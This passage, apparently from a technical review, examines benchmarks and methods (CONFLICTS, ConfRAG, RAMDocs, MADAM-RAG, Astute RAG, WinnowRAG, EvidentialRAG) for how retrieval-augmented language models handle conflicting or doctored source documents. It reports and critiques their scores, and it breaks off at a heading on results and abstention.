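| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

On average, the two-step prompt raised adherence by 9 points over the plain prompt, and giving the models the true conflict type raised it by 24. The models could therefore respond suitably to most queries once they had the right type, and much of the difficulty was in identifying it.

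The gains were very uneven across the types, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking show.

| Type | Plain | Two-step | True type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

For conflicting opinions, the two-step prompt doubled adherence, adding about 43 good responses. Across the other types combined, it produced about five fewer. The model's overall improvement therefore came entirely from disputed questions, where it had previously given one viewpoint or favoured one side. For queries without a conflict, the extra step made responses slightly worse, presumably because a wrong label can make the model describe a nonexistent dispute.

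Even giving models the true conflict type helped little with outdated information. The type indicates that some pages are old, but not which one is newest. Cattan and colleagues read 40 failed responses and found that models often hedged on these queries, and on queries without a conflict, by expressing uncertainty or listing several answers.

Answer recall, the share of responses that include the correct answer, hardly changed, averaging 89.6% across the models with the plain prompt and 89.2% with the true type. Giving the models the type therefore mainly affected what else they wrote. One response to the *Prison Break* question stated that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May. It counts towards recall because it contains the correct answer, but it also repeats the false date and so fails on behaviour.

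Recall could not have reflected the largest improvement, because it covers only the 228 queries with a single correct answer and so excludes every query with conflicting opinions. Its stability shows that type-aware prompts did not make models lose correct answers, but recall doesn't measure how well they summarized disputes.

Mishra and colleagues trained four models to do this reasoning instead of relying on the prompt. The models first judge whether each document supports an answer, then name one of the five types, and finally write an answer or refuse. Their F1 for refusals rose from at most 0.43 before training to at least 0.83 afterwards. It stayed high when the researchers cut the prompt from 1,965 words to 40. With the short prompt, models trained only on the final answers did worse than models trained on the full reasoning.

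### How far the scores depend on the judge

Adherence is a matter of judgement, so the scores depend on how reliable the judge is. For each response, the judge received the query, a description of the conflict type and its expected behaviour, and a few good and bad examples. Cattan and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings of 100 responses, and the two agreed on 89.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models under test, and language models can give higher scores to their own writing. This bias cannot explain the main result, because including the true conflict type in the prompt also raised adherence by 26 points for Qwen and 21 for GPT-4o. But that prompt gave the generator a description of the same type that the judge used for grading, so part of the gain probably comes from following the description rather than from understanding the documents better.

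Khatri and colleagues repeated this task using Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking as the generator, and had two different models judge its responses. The table compares their adherence scores with the original scores for the same generator.

| Prompt | Original study | Repeat, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Repeat, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.7 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Two-step | 75.1 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
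| True type | 88.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 |

Giving the model the true conflict type helped under both judges. Giving it the predicted type helped slightly under the first judge and not at all under the second. With the same judge model, the plain prompt scored 22 points higher in the repeat than in the original study, a larger difference than any gain from the two-step prompt. Changes to the hosted model and fewer examples in the judge's instructions may have contributed. For conflicting opinions, the plain prompt scored 82.4% in the repeat and 36.2% in the original study, but the original figure came from the thinking version of the model, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the size of the problem with disputed questions is clearly uncertain.

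Human checks do not show which scores are closer to the truth. The first judge in the repeat agreed with the majority of two annotators on 92 of 100 responses. Since about 90% of those responses were acceptable, a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a modest 0.46.

The standard also depends on choices about what readers need. Cattan and colleagues based the expected behaviours on how a person would typically respond, but other responses would be defensible. For an underspecified question, a system could ask what the user means instead of combining several answers. They set this option aside to keep one approach for all types of conflict. On a medical question, a neutral summary can give weak studies the same weight as strong ones.

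Choosing the conflict type can mean taking a side. The classification prompt's example of misinformation is a question about the capital of Israel, with Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the false one. Governments disagree about Jerusalem's status, so another annotator might have labelled this a conflict of opinions. The expected response would then be to explain the dispute instead of giving one answer.

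Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, avoid the choice of a type altogether. They split a response into individual claims and label each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim counts as conflicted if it has documents on both sides. The first of their two scores is the share of conflicted claims. The second is the average over all claims of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

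Lower scores are better. Suppose two pages recommend a vaccine for everyone and two others list exceptions for severe allergies. The claim that everyone should have the vaccine is conflicted, with a ratio of 2/4. If the response mentions the exceptions, all four pages support at least part of the claim, and the ratio falls to 0.

Liu and colleagues tested 100 contested questions from ConflictingQA. The strongest of their prompts for a balanced answer changed the share of conflicted claims little compared with a plain prompt, from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini and from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. Type-aware prompts had a much larger effect on conflicting opinions. A general request for balance may help less than a description of the conflict. Differences in how the answers were scored may also matter. A response that gives each side its own sentence would satisfy the CONFLICTS judge, but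 Liu and colleagues' method could count both sentences as conflicted claims.

### Sorting long web pages: ConfRAG

A response can sound balanced without showing which pages support which view. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with a benchmark called ConfRAG. It has 1,814 questions, some written by GPT-4o and others taken from Natural Questions and two other collections. Each question comes with an average of 9.58 web pages. The pages average about 2,025 words, several times the length of the passages in CONFLICTS.

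GPT-4o extracted an answer and its reasons from each page and grouped pages with the same answer. Two annotators checked the groups, and a third resolved disagreements. They found outright contradictions for 57.2% of the questions. The researchers removed pages that supported several conflicting answers, so the benchmark leaves out many of the balanced articles that a real search would return.

In the test, a model receives five of the pages and the number of groups to form. It must assign every page to exactly one group and write an answer with reasons for each. Yuan and colleagues score three things:

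- Answer clustering compares the model's groups V with the correct groups U by normalised mutual information, NMI(U, V) = 2 · I(U; V) / (H(U) + H(V)). H measures how finely a grouping divides the pages, and I measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. Identical groupings score 1.
- Answer coverage is M / √(N_model · N_correct), where M is the number of answers that match and the two N are the numbers of answers given by the model and the reference. An answer matches if it contains one of the reference answer's keywords.
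- Reason coverage applies the same calculation to the reasons within each matched answer, so a missed answer earns nothing for its reasons.

| Tested on ConfRAG | Answer clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.133 | 70.6% |
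| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 | 48.9% |
| Human volunteers | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% |

The volunteers, who worked on 150 of the questions, did better than every model on all three scores. GPT-4.1's average clustering score was close to 0.43, which is what a model would score if it grouped page 3 with pages 4 and 5 when it belongs with pages 1 and 2. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results do not show how well 2026 models would do.

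The averages also reflect both inaccurate groupings and invalid ones, which omit a page or use it twice and appear to count as 0. If they do, GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.61 on its valid groupings (0.466 / 0.763), and invalid groupings account for more than half of the gap between its average and the volunteers'. Yuan and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is reasoning, not the output format, but this calculation suggests that the format matters a good deal for clustering.

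The number of groups also distorts the clustering score. If a model divides five pages into four groups, only one pair of pages stays together, and the model scores 0.79 even if it picks the wrong pair. So the rise in the volunteers' average from 0.64 with two groups to 0.87 with four does not mean that they found four viewpoints easier to separate. The answer coverage scores are more plausible, since GPT-4.1's fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four.

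Measured by coverage, the volunteers recovered only about half of the answers and a quarter of the reasons, probably because keyword matching misses valid answers that are worded differently. Keyword matching can also accept wrong answers. One question asks whether children are more susceptible to radiation from electronic devices, and the keywords for the answer "yes" are "children", "radiation" and "electronic devices". The answer "children are not more susceptible to radiation from electronic devices" contains all three, so it would match too.

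## One agent per document: the RAMDocs dataset and MADAM-RAG

CONFLICTS assigns one type of conflict to each query, but a real search can return several types at once. In Wang and colleagues' example of Michael Jordan's birth year, two of the four documents give the valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A doctored biography of the player gives 1998, and a page about his early career gives no birth year.

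Always picking one answer would leave out one of the two men, and listing every answer would include the false year. Counting how many documents support each year doesn't help, because each year appears in only one document. The system has to treat 1963 and 1956 as answers about different men, which can both be right, and 1963 and 1998 as competing claims about the same man.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called RAMDocs to test how language models handle conflicting documents, and a method called MADAM-RAG to deal with the conflicts. MADAM-RAG has a language model read each document separately, then compares and revises the resulting answers over several rounds.

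### Building RAMDocs

RAMDocs contains 500 queries from AmbigDocs, a dataset that Lee, Ye and Choi published in 2024. Each AmbigDocs question contains a name that several entities share, and comes with documents that support a different answer for each entity. Wang and colleagues built their cases in four steps:

1. They randomly chose one to three of the valid answers to each question.
2. They searched the web for documents on each answer, split them into passages of up to 100 words, and kept one to three passages that contained the answer.
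3. They added up to two misinformation documents, which were retrieved passages with the correct answer replaced by a plausible wrong one.
4. They added up to two noise documents, which were irrelevant or of low quality.

On average, a query has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents. Of these documents, 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are noise. The number of documents supporting each answer varies by design, so an answer found in one document can be as valid as an answer found in three.

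The queries have an average of 0.61 misinformation documents each, so at least 39% of them have none. For those queries, the difficulty is finding every valid answer among the noise.

RAMDocs uses a strict form of exact match. An output is correct only if it includes every valid answer and no answer that comes solely from misinformation documents. For the Jordan question, "1963 and 1956" is correct, but "1963" alone and "1963, 1956 and 1998" are both wrong. Because one mistake makes the whole output wrong, a model that handled each of two valid answers and one false answer correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get the question right only 51% of the time (0.8³).

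### How MADAM-RAG works

The name stands for Multi-agent Debate for Ambiguity and Misinformation in RAG. An agent here is a call to a language model with its own document, and all agents use the same model. For a question q and documents d_1 to d_n, the method works as follows:

1. Each agent L_i reads the question and its own document, then writes an answer with an explanation:

   r_i^(1) = L_i(q, d_i)

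2. An aggregator A reads the agents' responses, but not the documents, and writes a combined answer y and an explanation e. In round t,

   (y^(t), e^(t)) = A(r_1^(t), …, r_n^(t))

3. In the next round, each agent receives this summary along with its document, and can keep or change its answer:

   r_i^(t) = L_i(q, d_i, y^(t−1), e^(t−1))

4. The process stops when every agent repeats its previous answer, r_i^(t) = r_i^(t−1), or after three rounds. The aggregator's last answer is the final one.

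In the Jordan example, the agents start with 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown". The agents with 1963 and 1956 should keep their answers once the summary makes clear that the years belong to two different men, and the aggregator should drop 1998.

Reading each document separately protects answers that appear in only a few of them. In a single context, the model could overlook one page about the professor among several about the player. With MADAM-RAG, the professor's page has its own agent, so the aggregator at least receives that agent's answer. Document order, which affected answers in earlier experiments, also doesn't influence what the agents write in the first round.

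This protection takes many more calls to the model than a standard RAG prompt, which takes one. Each round takes n + 1 calls for n documents, and the system needs at least two rounds to tell whether the answers have stopped changing. The total is between 2(n + 1) and 3(n + 1) calls, or 12 to 18 for five documents. Computation increases by a smaller factor than the number of calls because each agent reads only one document. But the system still processes every document two or three times, and every agent writes a new explanation in each round.

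### Astute RAG: memory as another source

The main rival in Wang and colleagues' tests is a method from Google, which Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Astute RAG*. It treats the model's parametric knowledge as an additional document:

1. The model writes a passage from memory about the question, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. It receives this passage together with the retrieved ones, each labelled by source. It groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones. This step can be repeated.
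3. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable one.

By default, the second and third steps share one prompt, so the method needs only two calls. Wang, Wan and colleagues report that it costs less than 5% more than ordinary RAG. In one example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage the model wrote wrongly named Zachary Levi, but four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and the model chose Lee.

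The test of Astute RAG used about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from a Google search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly from memory, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 61.7% with Astute RAG. For 19.2% of the questions, memory and retrieval led to conflicting answers. Memory was right in 47.4% of those cases and the documents in the other 52.6%, so always trusting one source would be right only about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of these cases.

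The original method gives only one final answer, which would lower its score on ambiguous questions. For their comparison, Wang and colleagues changed the final instruction so that the model selects every well-supported answer.

### Results on three datasets

Besides RAMDocs, the comparison uses 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs and 1,000 from FaithEval, a benchmark by Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024). FaithEval tests how models respond to documents that are inconsistent, contradict common knowledge or don't contain the answer. The comparison uses only the inconsistent documents, where each question has one correct answer. AmbigDocs tests whether a system keeps several valid answers, FaithEval tests whether it rejects a false one, and RAMDocs tests both.

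The table gives the percentage of correct answers by strict exact match.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| | Single prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No documents | 26.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| | Single prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
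| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No documents | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| | Single prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored highest with every model on every dataset. It beat a single prompt containing all the documents by 16 to 19 points on FaithEval, but by only 2 to 6 on RAMDocs. Llama's 1.8-point gain on RAMDocs amounts to nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

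The GPT-4o-mini results probably come from fewer than 500 questions. A score of 2.5% would mean 12.5 correct answers out of 500, which is impossible, while all twelve of the model's scores are possible with a sample of 200. If the sample was 200, the model's 3-point gain on RAMDocs represents only six questions.

On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% without documents and 21.0% with all of them in one prompt, so the contradictory documents made more answers wrong than they corrected. The same model scored 38.5% with MADAM-RAG, so the documents contained information it could use.

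Astute RAG beat the single prompt on FaithEval with all three models but did worse on AmbigDocs, where GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 51.5% to 15.0%. This is probably because, even with the changed instruction, the method has the model weigh groups of documents against each other. That suits a question with one right answer but can discard valid answers when the question is ambiguous.

The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of MADAM-RAG's design from the benefit of extra computation. In the Astute RAG experiments, a simpler method sampled several answers to the ordinary prompt and combined them, using about three times as many tokens. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 55.5% to 58.7% but lowered a small Mistral model's from 48.3% to 39.6%. Comparing MADAM-RAG with a single-prompt method that uses a similar amount of computation would show how much the separate agents contribute.

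### How much the debate adds

Wang and colleagues tested Llama with and without the aggregator and with different numbers of rounds. Without the aggregator, they joined the agents' answers together. These are the FaithEval scores.

| Final answer | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' answers joined together | 3.0 | 24.1 |
| Aggregator's answer | 37.8 | 43.1 |

The top row is calculated from the gains the paper reports. The paper gives a score of 30.0 for one round without the aggregator, but adding the reported gain of 21.1 points would bring that to 51.1, which is higher than the full method's score. A score of 3.0 fits the other figures and is more plausible, because a joined list will usually include the false answer.

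On FaithEval, one round with the aggregator scored 37.8%, compared with 27.3% for the single prompt. The next two rounds added 5.3 points, so about two thirds of MADAM-RAG's gain came before any agent had received another's answer.

On RAMDocs, later rounds seem to matter even less. In the first round, the aggregator raised F1 from 59.8 to 68.6. Two more rounds with the aggregator raised precision from 67.4 to 68.6 and slightly lowered recall. Wang and colleagues consider this a good trade because repeating misinformation can do more harm than omitting a valid answer. Still, an operator with five documents could stop after one round and get most of the benefit with six calls instead of up to 18.

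Two further tests used 200 queries each, all with two valid answers. In the imbalance test, which included no misinformation or noise, one answer always had one supporting document and the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the single prompt's score fell by up to 8%, apparently because the model more often left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score changed much less, as expected if the lone document's agent keeps giving its answer.

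In the misinformation test, each valid answer had one supporting document, and the researchers added one to three documents that all supported the same false answer. Scores for the single prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also dropped, but it stayed above the other two no matter how many false documents were added. Giving each document its own agent protects valid answers that few documents support, but false documents also get agents.

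### Telling a false document from a true one

Agents can exchange answers and reasons, but they can't look anything up. Suppose someone copies the Aldmere Museum's website and changes the director's name from "Ruth Amado" to "Clara Voss". If these are the only two documents, one agent reports Amado, the other reports Voss, and each can quote a clear statement from its document. Another round of debate wouldn't give either agent a reason to change its answer. The same would be true if Voss were the real director.

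To do better than guess, the system needs something that distinguishes the two pages, and there are three main possibilities:

- Other documents may support one side, which helps only if they are independent.
- The false page may contradict itself or known events, because the person who altered it changed only one detail.
- The model may know the answer from training. This works for famous people, but fails for obscure or recent facts, and outdated knowledge could favour the wrong page.

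In the Jordan example, the best evidence against the false birth year of 1998 is on a page that gives no birth year. According to that page, which covers the player's early career, he won a college championship in 1982 and joined the Chicago Bulls in 1984, so he can't have been born in 1998.

The worked example in the aggregator's prompt misses this. It labels that page's information useless and rejects 1998 because it differs from the "correct information" in the document that gives 1963, but it doesn't explain how to determine which document is correct. The example therefore shows a model what a good answer looks like, but not how to find the error.

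The published results don't show whether MADAM-RAG relies on the documents or on the model's memory. Llama answered 26.7% of the FaithEval questions correctly from memory and 43.1% with MADAM-RAG, but memory could still explain some of the gain, because a model may recognise a correct answer that it can't recall unaided. Questions about invented people, like those in Schuster and colleagues' source experiments, would rule out memory and show how much the agents can work out from the documents alone.

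### WinnowRAG: fewer agents for more documents

One agent per document becomes expensive when a system retrieves many. With 50 documents, three rounds of MADAM-RAG would take 153 calls. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, propose a method called WinnowRAG that assigns agents to groups of documents instead:

1. An embedding model turns each document, together with the question, into a vector. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into ten groups, and one agent answers from each group.
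2. A critic, which is another call to the same model, lists the distinct answers. Agents with similar answers merge, keeping only the documents that lie relatively close to the centres of both groups.
3. Each remaining agent presents its evidence, reasoning and answer. The critic either gives a final answer or names the agents it considers wrong.
4. Each rejected agent merges with the nearest remaining one. Its documents stay only if they lie close enough to the remaining agent's group and far enough from the rejected one. The next round then begins with the critic's feedback.

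For the merger in step 4, let d_i(x) be the distance of document x from the centre of the remaining agent's group, and d_j(x) its distance from the rejected agent's. T_i and T_j are the averages of these distances over all documents in the two groups. The method keeps x if

d_j(x) − d_i(x) > T_j − T_i

If the clustering puts a useful document in the wrong group, the method can therefore keep the document even when it removes that group's agent. With ten groups and three rounds, the method needs at most 44 calls regardless of the number of documents, and fewer when agents merge.

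On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B scored 66.8% with WinnowRAG. The best competing method without training scored 62.1%, and a simpler prompt with two worked examples scored 60.1%. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, WinnowRAG's lead over the best competitor shrank to 1.8 points.

Repeated rounds mattered more in WinnowRAG than in MADAM-RAG. WinnowRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 60.3% after one round to 66.8% after three and 67.4% after four, then fell slightly with further rounds. One difference is that each round of WinnowRAG can remove documents, while MADAM-RAG's agents reread the same ones.

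WinnowRAG doesn't solve the problem of telling true from false, since its critic also has to decide which agents are wrong without outside evidence. Ambiguity is another risk, because the two Michael Jordans would probably end up with different agents, and a critic looking for one correct answer could reject the professor's. The main comparison doesn't measure how often this would happen, since its five datasets don't include RAMDocs.

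### Reading documents separately in 2026 tests

About 69% of the documents in RAMDocs support a valid answer, whereas Wang, Wan and colleagues found that roughly 70% of their Google passages did not directly contain the correct answer. If MADAM-RAG were run on search results like these, most of its agents would have nothing useful to report.

This may explain a poor result in Korn's *Architecture Matters* (2026), a single-author preprint. Korn rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 Natural Questions items, each with ten retrieved passages. At least one passage contained the evidence, and none had been altered. MADAM-RAG answered 56.6% of the questions correctly, while a single prompt to the same model answered about 92% correctly. MADAM-RAG gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions and a wrong answer to about 2%. It seems to have abstained too often when most agents found no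 answer.

In the rebuilt version, agents see each other's full responses between rounds, while in the published description they see the aggregator's summary. Korn took this difference from Wang and colleagues' code, so it is unclear which version produced the original scores. It could explain some of the missing answers.

A second 2026 study, *X-MADAM-RAG* by Kang, Fu and Zhao, shows problems that can arise when each agent extracts an answer on its own. It used RAMDocs to build 300 cases with Chinese and English documents. Qwen2.5-7B extracts an answer from each document separately, with no debate rounds. The method then groups matching answers by fixed rules and reports a conflict if more than one group remains.

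Kang and colleagues' method reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for a single prompt, but a simple program that looked for phrases such as "the answer is" scored 100%. When they removed those phrases from 100 cases, the program's accuracy fell to 0%, their method's to 30% and the single prompt's to 65%. The grouping step still scored 100% when it was given the correct answer from each document, so the failures came from extraction. The test used one small model and didn't include MADAM-RAG's debate, which could correct some extraction errors.

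Other 2026 work leaves open how MADAM-RAG performs with smaller or newer models. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) compares ways of assessing documents with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but excludes MADAM-RAG because that method relies on models of 70 billion or more. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on RAMDocs, but the task is to find and repair contradictions among snippets, so its results cannot be compared with the exact-match scores.

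On current evidence, MADAM-RAG is hard to justify as the default. It helps most when documents contradict each other and one answer is right, and it may leave many ordinary questions unanswered. Having one model judge each document within a single call, as Mishra and colleagues trained their models to do, takes less computation. An operator could also reserve the separate agents for questions whose documents conflict, but the system would need a reliable way to detect conflicts before it answers.

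## Detecting and scoring a contradiction before answering: EvidentialRAG

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) presents a method that calculates how far the retrieved passages disagree before the system answers. Depending on the result, the system answers directly, describes the disagreement or abstains. Any method of this kind depends on a language model detecting the contradiction.

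### How well models notice contradictions

In 2023, Hong and colleagues worked on part of this problem by fine-tuning a discriminator to tell genuine passages from ones with altered facts. In 2024, Hou and colleagues built WikiContradict from real contradictions tagged in Wikipedia.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, generated contradictions instead, starting from questions with known answers. They had Llama-3-70B invent other answers and write a text in support of each one. Two texts that support different answers form a contradictory pair. On pairs of short texts, Claude 3 Sonnet found 73.4% of the conflicts (recall), and 97.2% of the conflicts it reported were real (precision). GPT-3.5-turbo had a recall of 20.4% and a precision of 89.4%. Models trained specifically to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another could do better. The best of them found 88.8% of conflicts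 between paragraphs, with a precision of 93.1%.

A model that fails to detect a conflict can give an arbitrary answer. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to answer from two contradictory texts, Claude 3 Sonnet followed one text without giving a reason 23.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38.1% of the time.

A retriever usually returns more than two documents, and 20 documents already make 190 pairs. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, therefore tested whether a model can check a whole set in one prompt. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to insert contradictions into sets of documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Of their 1,867 sets, 700 had no contradiction and the rest had one of three types:

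- In a pair contradiction, two documents make incompatible statements.
- In a self-contradiction, one document contradicts itself.
- In a conditional contradiction, a third document makes two others incompatible. For example, one document describes a family's tropical holiday every winter, another describes their skiing every winter, and a third states that they take only one holiday a year.

Claude 3 Sonnet did best when it reasoned step by step, with a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 56.6%. It classified 71.0% of the sets correctly. Always reporting a contradiction would have been correct for 62.5% of them, and six of the eight combinations of model and prompt scored below that.

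Llama-3.3-70B found 89% of the pair contradictions but only 33% of the self-contradictions. Claude 3 Sonnet found 83% and 45%. Detection rates for conditional contradictions generally fell between those for the other two types, but the conditional labels are less certain. Human annotators recognised only 17 of 40, and in the published example the first two documents are identical, so they can't contradict each other.

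### Contradictions that take several steps to see

In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) tested contradictions that a reader can find only by combining statements. They started from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Given a small network of connected facts, one language model wrote changes that contradicted the original, and another turned both versions into text. Human reviewers removed trivial or incoherent cases. The benchmark has 1,080 pairs of texts, each with one to four conflicts.

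A conflict is direct (single-hop) if one relation contradicts another, and indirect (multi-hop) if the contradiction follows only from several relations together. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model detected a conflict and the percentage in which it also located every conflict correctly.

| Model and score | One direct | Four direct | One indirect | Four indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
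| Average of five models, detected | 70.9 | 87.6 | 46.1 | 69.2 |
| Average of five models, located | 63.0 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detected | 85.6 | 98.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, located | 78.9 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 24.0 |
| o1, detected | 87.0 | 98.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| o1, located | 86.5 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 12.0 |

Conflicts are easier to detect when a pair contains several of them, but locating them all is harder. In a small pilot, three human annotators detected 92.5% of conflicts and located 83.3%.

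Every pair in MAGIC contains a conflict, so a model that always reported one would score 100% for detection. GPT-4o-mini's lead over o1 on indirect conflicts could therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to report conflicts. But it also located more of them, which suggests that this tendency isn't the whole explanation.

Some of the indirect conflicts are debatable. In one example, the first text places the Staroye Kryukovo district in Moscow, while the second states that Moscow borders Odintsovo and that Odintsovo contains the district. These statements conflict only if neighbouring territories can't share a district, but the models were told to ignore prior knowledge, so reporting no conflict would be defensible.

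These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones also miss contradictions, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in the tests by Khatri and colleagues.

Checking every pair of documents with a language model is expensive, and *ConflictRAG* describes a cheaper procedure. A small classifier judges each pair from the documents' vectors, and a language model rechecks pairs for which the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. On 5,000 pairs, the classifier alone was 89.2% accurate and cost nothing in model calls. The combination was 90.8% accurate and cost $12.80, while the language model alone was 95.1% accurate and cost $34. Because most pairs don't conflict, accuracy overstates how well all three methods detect conflicts. The combination found 85.6% of the conflicts.

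### Turning passages into evidence

EvidentialRAG replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. It gives each passage a total weight of 1, which it divides between the possible answers and an uncommitted share. A passage that says little about the question leaves most of its weight uncommitted. The method works as follows:

1. A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads each of the five retrieved passages together with the question. It extracts the answer that passage i supports, if there is one, and assigns an evidence score e_ij of zero or more to each candidate answer j.
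2. The system merges different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", so that they don't count as a disagreement. This leaves M candidate answers.
3. It converts the scores of each passage into a belief b_ij in each answer and an uncommitted share u_i:

   S_i = Σ_j (e_ij + 1), b_ij = e_ij / S_i, u_i = M / S_i

4. It combines the passages one at a time into a single set of beliefs, with a final uncommitted share U.
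5. If U is below 0.35, a larger model (Llama-3-70B-Instruct) answers directly. If U is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, the model explains that the sources disagree and summarises the competing answers. From 0.65 upwards, it abstains.

The values e_ij + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes the plausibility of each way of dividing the probability among the candidates. With little evidence, many divisions remain plausible. As evidence grows, the distribution narrows and the uncommitted share shrinks.

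Suppose the candidates for director of the Aldmere Museum are Ruth Amado and Clara Voss. A page with an evidence score of 18 for Amado and 0 for Voss has S = 20, which gives a belief of 0.9 in Amado and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The café page scores 0 for both, so S = 2 and its whole weight is uncommitted, and combining it with another page changes nothing. Four useless passages therefore don't prevent an answer from the fifth, whereas such passages may have done so in Korn's test of MADAM-RAG.

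The number of candidates also affects the result. If other passages introduced three more names, the same score of 18 would leave 5/23, or 0.22, uncommitted, and the page would count as less certain even though its text had not changed.

### Combining two sources that disagree

Suppose now that the system retrieves the museum's website and the doctored copy that names Voss. The website has 0.9 on Amado and the copy has 0.9 on Voss, and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. To combine them, Hossain and colleagues adapt Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. For passages a and b, with beliefs b_a(j) and b_b(j) in answer j,

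K = Σ b_a(r) · b_b(s), over all pairs of different answers r and s

n_j = b_a(j) · b_b(j) + b_a(j) · u_b + u_a · b_b(j)

h = u_a · u_b

K is the weight in conflict, n_j is the support for answer j, and h is the weight that both passages leave uncommitted. In the example, K = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, each name has a support of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and h = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. K, h and the supports for the two names add up to 1.

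Dempster's normalised rule discards the 0.81 and divides everything else by the remaining 0.19. Only 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05, stays uncommitted, so two flatly contradictory pages seem to leave almost no uncertainty. Yager's rule instead moves all 0.81 to the uncommitted share, which becomes 0.82. EvidentialRAG moves a fraction λ of it and divides the rest among the answers in proportion to their support:

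U = h + λK, b(j) = (1 − U) · n_j / Σ n

The default is λ = 0.6, and λ = 1 corresponds to Yager's rule. With EvidentialRAG's thresholds, the rules lead to three different responses.

| Rule | Amado | Voss | Uncommitted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster, normalised | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Direct answer |
| EvidentialRAG, λ = 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Describe the disagreement |
| Yager, λ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | Abstain |

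Describing the disagreement is a sensible response here because it doesn't require EvidentialRAG to distinguish the real page from the doctored one, which it can't do any better than debating agents could.

With three or more passages, the result depends on their order, which Hossain and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a second page supports Amado with 0.9. If the Voss page comes last, U is 0.54 and the system describes the disagreement, because the two Amado pages have already built up a belief of 0.99 and the Voss page creates a large conflict. If the Voss page comes first or second, U is 0.19 and the system answers Amado, because the early conflict leaves half of the weight uncommitted and most of it then goes to Amado. Dempster's normalised rule gives the same result in every order.

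The calculation also treats every passage as an independent source. If the system retrieved two copies of the doctored page and one copy of the real website, it could give "Voss" as a direct answer. The system doesn't distinguish between types of conflict either, so it would present the birth years of the two Michael Jordans as a disagreement even though both are right.

### Results and the cost of abstaining

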